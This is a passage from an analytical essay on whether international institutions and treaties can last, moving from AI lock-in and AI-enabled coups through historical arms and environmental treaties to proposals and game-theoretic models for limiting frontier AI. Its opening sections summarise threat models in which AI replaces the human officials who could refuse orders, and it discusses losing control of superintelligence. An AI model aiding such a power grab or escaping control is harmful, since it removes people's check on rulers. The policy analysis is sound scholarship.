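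Caplan presents these numbers as guesses, and he has only a handful of regimes to draw on. His reasoning about foreign influence is still persuasive, because foreign pressure or example played some part in the end of most of those regimes. It also covers part of what Koenig-Archibugi's simulation leaves out. The absence of other states may have little effect on how long a world democracy survives, but it probably makes a world tyranny last longer.

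Even a secure tyrant has so far needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's jobs. A small group could then seize power, and perhaps keep it, without many people's cooperation.

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, takes this reasoning much further. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do all the work that people can. The essay argues that with AGI an institution could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It has to solve three problems to do so:

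1. It has to preserve its aims. A written constitution leaves later readers to argue about its meaning, but the founders could store their aims in an AI system that understands them and can apply them to new cases. The institution could keep many digital copies and correct any that changed.
2. It has to carry the aims out. Human officials grow old, die and change their minds. AI officials could all share the original aims, and the institution could restore an earlier version of any that drifted.
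3. It has to defend itself. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to protect itself, no rival could overthrow it.

Copying and correction are very effective against random faults. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the institution follows the majority. The chance that most copies are corrupted at once is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. These figures assume the faults are independent. If the founders made a mistake in the original, every copy would have it, and the checks would preserve it.

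The claim depends on somebody solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Even then, to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an institution could have no more than about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of failing each year. Nothing in human history shows that an organization can be that reliable. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such an institution is possible, and they leave open whether anyone will want to build it. This limit matters because the powers they have in mind would first have to agree on what to preserve, and those powers may prefer to keep the right to change their minds.

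In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly that events within our lifetimes could have lasting effects on how good the future is, even if nobody locks in a complete set of aims. He is disputing the common assumption that, extinction aside, the effects of anything we do now will fade over the very long run. He discusses institutions run by AGI, people who never die, and generations that design the characters of their successors. He also suggests that history may become less changeable once few important technologies are left to discover.

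Each of these would remove something that has upset established orders in the past, such as the death of rulers or the invention of new weapons. It is much harder to say whether removing them would be enough, because unfamiliar sources of change could take their place. MacAskill's case is better as a reason for caution than as a forecast. A founder who thought a constitution had even a 5% chance of being permanent should take far more care over its amendment rules than one who expected it to last a century.

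In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes what he calls the lock-in paradox. To prevent any one group from fixing its values forever, people may have to make some institutions very hard to change, such as those that protect free debate and the power to remove rulers. For a world state, this would mean entrenching elections and the amendment procedure while leaving most laws open to revision. Its founders might also let members keep some armed forces and a right to leave. That would make civil war or secession more likely but would give people a way out if the elections stopped working.

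## What past treaties show

Nobody has founded a world state, so the evidence about how one would fare is indirect. Treaties have left a long record, though they bind governments far less tightly than a world state would. They fail in the same two ways a world state could. Governments never agreed on some treaties, and they broke, left or outgrew others.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

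In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, President Truman's appointee to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and would license and inspect the rest. According to the text of the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once this system was working and punishments for violations were in place.

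Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months. Only after that would they consider how to make sure everyone complied, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the order mattered so much because Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, which would have told the Americans how much uranium the Soviet Union had before they gave up anything comparable. The Americans could then have abandoned the process with little loss, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its ore, and that the United States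 was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Inspectors might also have found the plants that an American air raid would need to hit. Gromyko's order put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

In the earlier example of a treaty that deepens by stages, bringing in inspectors first kept the treaty stable throughout. That example assumed that both parties lost equally from inspection. In 1946, inspection would have exposed the Soviet Union's main secrets while doing the United States very little harm. Putting inspection first therefore made an agreement hard to reach, even though it was the safest order for keeping one.

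Baruch had built his plan on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a State Department study from March 1946 that contained a similar trade-off. The report proposed spreading the authority's plants across many countries so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed, which would have made joining safer. But Baruch warned in his speech that a state that seized one of these plants might have a bomb within twelve months, while a state starting from nothing might need several years. The plants would have shortened the *breakout time*, the time a party that leaves or cheats needs to gain the advantage the agreement was meant to deny it.

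Baruch also put much of his effort into demanding that no great power be able to veto the punishment of violators. The columnist Walter Lippmann and Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought the point irrelevant. They reasoned that the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be the threat of war, which the other powers could make without a vote.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

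Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw mostly on published histories, conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Apart from the dispute over stages, they find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have told the Americans enough without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no need to trade it away. Better diplomacy would probably not have helped, though unlikely changes in circumstances might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military parity between the two powers. They add that even if the two sides had reached an agreement, it might have broken down quickly, since monitoring was difficult and relations were getting worse.

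Stalin's own papers mostly support this verdict. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. The Department of Energy history therefore slightly overstates the case in saying that neither side showed any inclination to change its position. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto, and Holloway doesn't infer that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

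If so, the episode is good evidence that these two governments could not have agreed in 1946. It is much weaker evidence about governments that both want an agreement but cannot settle the order of steps.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Five naval powers had solved a version of the ordering problem 24 years earlier. On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to limit their fleets. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) allows the Americans and the British 525,000 tons each of replacement capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The three largest navies had to disable their surplus ships within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. All three gave up ships over the same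 period, so none had to disarm first and hope the others would follow.

They could do this because each already had a large fleet, whereas in 1946 only one side had atomic bombs. Battleships also take years to build and are very hard to hide. The parties reported their new ships to one another and used no inspectors.

Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one because the limits applied to a stronger rival too. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific. The Americans and the British also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

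But leaders of the Japanese navy disliked the limits, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts, and the wider settlement in Asia broke down after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from JACAR, Japan's centre for Asian historical records, describes how the United States then warned that it might no longer feel bound by its promise about fortifications, because Japan had broken a separate treaty on China. The governments had negotiated the treaties as a package, and the failure of one weakened the others.

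On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would terminate the naval treaty. Cordell Hull (1934), the American Secretary of State, noted in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that the treaty would stay in force until the end of 1936. This was the earliest date on which any party could end it, and Japan gave notice two days before the deadline. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the system of ratios and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they declined. Hull answered that all nations were entitled to equal security, but that nations with different defensive needs should not have equal armaments.

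The Washington Naval Treaty was in force for a little over thirteen years. It was stable enough if its purpose was to interrupt a battleship race for about a decade, although navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. It failed as a lasting settlement. Years of compliance did not produce the allegiance that Rawls hoped for, perhaps because the Japanese navy resented being allowed fewer battleships than the British and American navies.

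### Leaving lawfully, and running out of time

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 ended through a lawful withdrawal rather than a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to restrict their defences against long-range missiles. This left each side exposed to the other's missiles, so neither needed to build more to get through a shield. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002.

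President George W. Bush argued that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states", and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. So the country's incentives to stay in the treaty had changed, partly because of states that had never joined it. Russia responded the day after the US withdrawal took effect by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

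New START, which took effect in 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the parties used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. Because it allowed no second extension, keeping the limits in force would have required a new agreement. With an expiry date of this kind, whether an arrangement lasts depends on whether the parties can reach agreement again, and relations between the two governments had become far worse than when they negotiated the original.

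*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the termination clauses of these and several other treaties. None of the clauses sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly deal with members that want to leave before then.

| Treaty | How a member may leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years' notice, effective from the end of 1936 | Japan, which ended the treaty for all five |
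| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea, though many members don't recognize its exit |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| ABM Treaty | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States |
| Montreal Protocol | One year's notice, after an initial four years | Nobody |
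| Paris Agreement | One year's notice, after an initial three years | The United States, twice |

Exit terms explain little of the difference in how these treaties fared. Three of them have almost the same clause allowing withdrawal over extraordinary events, yet one has ended and the other two have nearly universal membership. A long notice period only delays a government that has decided to leave.

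Countries can also stay in a treaty without doing what it requires. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties and no inspectors. But the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin later admitted. Only one country has left the Paris Agreement on climate change, but by September 2025 just 57 of its 194 parties had submitted the national plans due in February.

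### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 parties. It recognizes five nuclear-armed states. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons and accept international inspection. Its original term was 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

North Korea announced in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed the decision before the notice ran out, and withdrew again in 2003. It tested its first nuclear weapon three years later. According to Finke, no other member has used the withdrawal clause. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had pursued a nuclear bomb while a member. Governments then drew up a stronger inspection agreement, which many members have adopted. The treaty recovered in both cases, as stability in Rawls's sense requires.

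The viability of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less clear. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. North Korea joined but still built them. Most of the other members did not strongly want nuclear weapons or relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, so they gave up little by complying. They also had a good reason to stay, since each was safer if its neighbours stayed too. The treaty probably helped by letting governments check on one another, but nobody can say how many members would have built weapons without it.

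### Why Montreal did better than Kyoto

Two environmental treaties allow a closer comparison. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012.

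The Montreal Protocol now has 197 member states. None has left, and they have phased out almost all production of CFCs. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and Canada left in 2012, when it was far from meeting its target. Japan and Russia accepted no targets for Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created those targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

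| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to enter into force | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world consumption | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of rich countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
| Time from adoption to entry into force | About 15 months | Just over 7 years |
| Trade with outsiders | Bans on trade in the controlled chemicals and some products | No restrictions |
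| Developing countries | Ten years' grace, then limits, with a fund to cover the extra costs | No limits; rich countries could earn credits by paying for projects there |
| Substitutes | Available or in development, at modest cost | Expensive for most uses of fossil fuels |

The entry-into-force thresholds can't explain the difference, because Montreal's required ratification by countries responsible for a larger share of the problem. Kyoto's threshold did delay the treaty, however. The United States accounted for 36% of the relevant emissions and Russia for 17%, so Russia's ratification became essential only after the United States had refused to ratify. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

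Cost better explains that refusal. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), compares what American officials and economists expected the two treaties to do for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of Montreal at about $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits to Americans would have been well over $1 trillion. For Kyoto, a leading economic model gave costs of about $325 billion and benefits of about $12 billion. These figures depend heavily on how one values deaths and damage far in the future, but the contrast is too large for moderate errors to reverse.

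The fund and the trade bans help explain why nearly every other country joined Montreal. Low costs can't explain it, because poorer countries had less to gain from preventing skin cancer and more need of cheap refrigeration. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create the fund. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade bans gave other countries a further reason to join, since outsiders would lose suppliers and customers. The bans also discouraged companies from moving production to countries without limits. In the earlier pollution example, trade penalties of this kind made full membership stable.

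The bans would have been much less useful without the low costs, because they hurt outsiders only once many large economies have joined, and the first countries to join need another reason to do so. The bans were also easy to carry out because they covered only a few chemicals and the products that used them. Almost everything in world trade takes fossil fuel to make, so similar penalties under Kyoto would have been far more expensive to impose, and countries might not have believed they would be imposed.

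The most plausible explanation is that cheap substitutes brought the first members into the Montreal Protocol, while money and trade measures brought in the rest and kept them there. The substitutes were cheap partly because of Montreal itself, since companies had more reason to develop them once governments had committed to limits. Kyoto's penalties were also weak. A country that missed its target would have its next allowance cut by 1.3 times the excess, but it could avoid the cut by refusing to accept a new target. The two treaties differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

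### How often treaties fail

Larger datasets give some idea of how typical these cases are. *Exiting Treaties* (2005), by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, counted about 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,000 multilateral agreements since 1945. *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organizations over roughly the same period. Since each organization has many members and has usually existed for decades, a particular member is very unlikely to leave in a given year.

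Decay without formal exit is much more common. Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), examined international economic organizations and judged that only about half were working properly. Around a tenth were dead, and nearly two-fifths were "zombies" that still operated but made little progress towards their goals. If these proportions hold more widely, an institution that survives is quite likely to fail the test of viability.

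There is no general rate at which states break treaties, because treaties require very different things and governments hide many violations. Military alliances are easier to study, since a war shows whether the allies keep their word. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2018) found that states honoured these commitments 66% of the time before 1945 but 22% of the time between 1945 and 2003. These figures probably understate how reliable alliances are. An attacker is more likely to start a war when it expects its victim's allies to stay out, and an alliance that deters every attack is not counted.

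### The treaties that nobody signed

A more serious bias affects nearly all evidence of this kind, because governments mostly sign treaties they expect to keep, as Fearon warned. Kyoto is an example. A later study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period met their obligations, although nine had to buy credits from abroad. That record leaves out the United States, which never joined, and Canada, which left before it could be found in breach. Several former communist countries met their targets easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990.

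Suppose governments consider 100 treaties. Fifty are easy to keep, and each would have a 95% chance of lasting if signed. The other fifty are hard and would each have a 20% chance. If governments sign 40 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones, about 87% of the signed treaties will last, but only about 34% of the unsigned ones would have lasted. Someone who used the record of signed treaties to judge a rejected proposal would be far too optimistic about its chance of lasting.

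The bias can also run in the opposite direction. In Fearon's model, states bargain longest over the agreements they expect to last, so some proposals may have failed because they would have been durable. Determining the direction of the bias requires knowing why governments rejected each proposal, which takes detailed history like the one Zaidi and Dafoe assembled for the Baruch Plan.

Statistical methods can correct for part of the problem. Members of the International Monetary Fund promise not to restrict certain payments abroad when they accept its Article VIII. Earlier research had found that members who made this promise restricted such payments less than other members did. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein accounted for the conditions that lead governments to accept the article, and found that the commitment itself had much less effect than the simple comparison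 suggested. But such corrections need many similar cases, some with the commitment and some without, and a new kind of treaty has none.

Unforeseen shocks offer another way around the problem, because governments can't have chosen their treaties with those shocks in mind. The collapse of the Soviet Union tested the ABM Treaty and the NPT at the same time. The ABM Treaty lasted another decade before the United States left. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their territory, joined the NPT as non-nuclear states and sent the weapons to Russia. They did so under heavy American and Russian pressure, and in return for money and security assurances. The NPT is still in force, but Russia broke its assurances to Ukraine in 2014, which will make similar bargains harder to reach.

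## Whether states could reach an agreement to limit frontier AI

No treaty limits how capable AI systems may become, so there is no record of states keeping or breaking one. Most proposals aim at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Proponents fear that the race to improve these systems will lead to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive work, before anybody knows how to control it. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier systems, so reaching an agreement depends mainly on those two governments.

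### The most detailed proposal

The fullest draft agreement appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems in the meantime.

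The central rule is a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computation used to train an AI system. Training repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers until it performs well. Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. More training computation generally produces a more capable system, so the cap also roughly limits capability.

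| Training computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing system | Prohibited |

The cap is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers have trained much larger models. Scher and his co-authors chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

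Because inspectors can count chips but can't see calculations, members would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at half its theoretical speed, a cluster that size would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about 15 days to perform 10²².

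The draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better methods let developers do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a little over four years of research would let someone do with 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today. One invention can also bring years of progress at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The research restrictions may be the hardest part to negotiate, since governments would have to ban work that they now subsidize and that many researchers publish openly.

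The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could admit other states later. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions, and members could even disrupt a project that continued regardless. These penalties resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, but they would hurt outsiders sooner because the two founders and their allies dominate the supply of chips. The agreement could therefore start with two members, avoiding most of the difficulty of getting many states to join at once. Other countries would still have to join later, because Scher and his co-authors think the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years if nobody prevented it.

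They admit that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders would agree to one if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. They are predicting what governments would do if leaders accepted an estimate that many experts dispute. In Guillery's terms, the agreement may be within reach, but only if leaders' beliefs can change.

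The draft addresses this problem through staged adoption. Governments would first take steps to build confidence and make their AI programmes more transparent, then accept stricter limits as their concern grew. Scher and his co-authors point out that arms control has usually developed this way, but they warn that delay makes the final agreement harder to verify, because chips spread and new methods may need fewer of them. Once someone has trained a system that can do harm or automate AI research, members would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. A startlingly capable new system, the event most likely to alarm governments, could therefore also make the draft inadequate.

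### When a pause would serve a state's interest

Many critics think concern about AI would not lead states to agree to limits. In response to a call for prohibition in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced more than $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence. On this view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by continuing to develop AI regardless of what the other does.

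Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first, and the winner may lose control of what it has built. They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, as in the earlier two-state game, in which each would race only if it doubted that the other would hold back.

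Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each description is right. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't gone through peer review, and two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or to pause, and five quantities determine the result:

- *Δ*, the capability gap, is how far the leading state is ahead.
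- *σ*, the uncertainty, is how loosely the result depends on capability. When it is small, the stronger state almost always wins.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- *C*, the cost of losing control, falls on both states.
- *s*, the safety level, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 if the winner paused and 0.85 if it raced, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

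If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its capability lead. This is 50% when the states are equally capable. Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's capability lead. When σ is 0.1, a state that does this against an equally capable rival wins 82% of the time.

Suppose the states are equal and W is 1, so the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 if C is above 1.59. A mutual pause is therefore stable if losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as winning would be good. A state whose rival is racing has much less reason to pause. Pausing would leave it with only an 18% chance of winning safely, and would be worthwhile only if C is above 8.86.

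The general conditions, in which q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice and B = (1 − s)/σ, are:

- Keep a mutual pause if C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1.
- Pause while the rival races if C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

Roussel and his co-authors use these thresholds to separate four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table applies their formulas to three sizes of lead, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Each entry is a range of C.

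| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | None | Above 8.86 |
| 73% | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | None | Above 4.31 |
| 88% | Below 1.35 | None | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

In the Trust range, a pause would last, but neither state will start one if it is sure that the other will race. But certainty is a strong assumption. For equal states, the formulas imply that a state should pause if it puts the chance of the other pausing at 79% or more when C is 2, 48% or more when C is 3, and 20% or more when C is 5. Greater fear of losing control therefore makes a mutual pause easier to start, even when that fear is far too low for either state to pause alone.

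The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. Every row below is for equal states.

| Case | Chance that a racer beats a pausing rival | C needed to keep a mutual pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 82% | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 68% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 62% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
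| Racing carries a 30% risk | 95% | 0.58 | 21.27 |

Lowering the winner's advantage helps in both columns, which suggests a credible promise to share the benefits of AI would make a pause easier to reach. The last two rows are less intuitive, because doubling the risk of racing makes a state much less willing to pause alone. This happens because the model uses the same number for the danger of racing and the speed it brings. A state that cuts more corners might well go faster, but nobody knows whether danger and speed rise together in this way.

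### What "pause" means in the models

A more basic limitation is that the model assumes one state always wins. Two states that pause still develop superintelligence, but do so safely, and one of them gets the prize. The model includes uncertainty about which state wins, but not about whether either can. It therefore describes a careful race better than the halt that Scher and his co-authors want.

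The difference matters most for the leading state. In the model, a mutual pause preserves most of the leader's advantage, so the leader needs less persuading than the laggard. But Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that a real halt would give up the American lead.

Suppose instead that pausing means stopping, that each state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, and that a state racing alone is sure to win. With W at 1, a mutual halt is stable if C is at least 2.33. But a state never gains by stopping alone, however large C is, because the rival's race still carries the same 15% risk and the state that stopped has given up its own chance of winning. Safe Harmony is therefore no longer possible, and states need to trust each other to stop however much they fear catastrophe.

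Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organization RAND, reach a similar result with a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two states each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards AGI. The first to develop it gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the other still develops AGI first with probability *x*.

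A state that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less, they are in a coordination game, where it is also stable for both to keep a normal pace. With a first-mover advantage of 1 and *x* at 0.18, as in the base case above, the gain is 0.32. A 15% chance of losing about 2.1 would cancel it, and that loss isn't far from the threshold of 1.59.

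In this model, it is always an equilibrium for both states to accelerate, because once one does, the other suffers the shared harm whether or not it accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress the need for ways to show that each side is holding back. The normal pace in the model still leads to AGI, so this model doesn't describe a halt either.

They also assume that both governments see the same risks. If the gain from accelerating alone is 0.32, and one government puts the harm at 0.6 while the other puts it at 0.1, the second will accelerate whatever the first does. The first will foresee this and accelerate too. An agreement therefore requires both governments to be concerned about the risks, and each to know that the other is.

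Both papers discuss what might happen if states chose repeatedly. Roussel and his co-authors leave this to later work, but suggest that a state might pause until further safety work gained it less than getting ahead of its rival would. The RAND team models it. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI doesn't arrive, and the states collect some interim return from the AI they have. When each state commits to one pace throughout, a normal pace is stable if

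r₁ − r₂ > [(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c],

where r₁ is the interim return to each state when neither accelerates, and r₂ is the return to a state that accelerates alone. If AGI is far off, *p* is close to 1 and the interim returns decide the matter.

This helps only if, in the meantime, states benefit more from holding back than from accelerating. The opposite seems more likely at present, since investors and customers reward companies for having the best model. States could make cooperation easier to sustain by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side did. If AGI were far enough away, they would then only need to benefit more when both hold back than when both accelerate. But they would have to detect the acceleration, and the threat would deter little if AGI might arrive in the next round. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,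 2026), another RAND study, adds risks that build up over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

The critics' claim that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma depends, in these models, on what the two governments believe about the dangers of frontier AI and the benefits of developing it first. Governments can revise both beliefs. The models don't show which game the two countries are actually playing.

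### What had changed by December 2026

Public concern is high, at least in the United States. Roussel and his co-authors cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a poll in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. As with the surveys on world government, support might fall during a campaign over a real treaty, when opponents would bring up its cost and the possibility that China would cheat.

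It is harder to tell what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues infer that governments see a growing danger. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and the AI safety institutes that several of those countries then founded. These show that governments had noticed the risk, but not how they weighed it against winning the AI race. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

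Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, have since begun to discuss the subject directly. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't imply that the two sides share Scher's worry.

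In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

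Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The commitment extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

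These steps match the first stage that Scher and his co-authors propose, and such a channel between the two governments could be valuable in an accident. They are weaker evidence that either government would accept limits. They aren't costly signals in Kydd's sense, because a state that meant to race could agree to all of them and lose very little.

The rivalry has barely eased. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. On 20 November Trump said the two countries could set up safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That remark implies a winner's advantage close to 1, the least favourable value in the Roussel model.

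Trump has also rejected limits in principle. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good", though he also said "we have to watch it". A diplomat preparing the leaders' next meeting, which they expected to hold at the G20 summit in Miami in December, has to take this position as given. The US position could change after his term ends in January 2029, but companies may have built much more dangerous systems by then.

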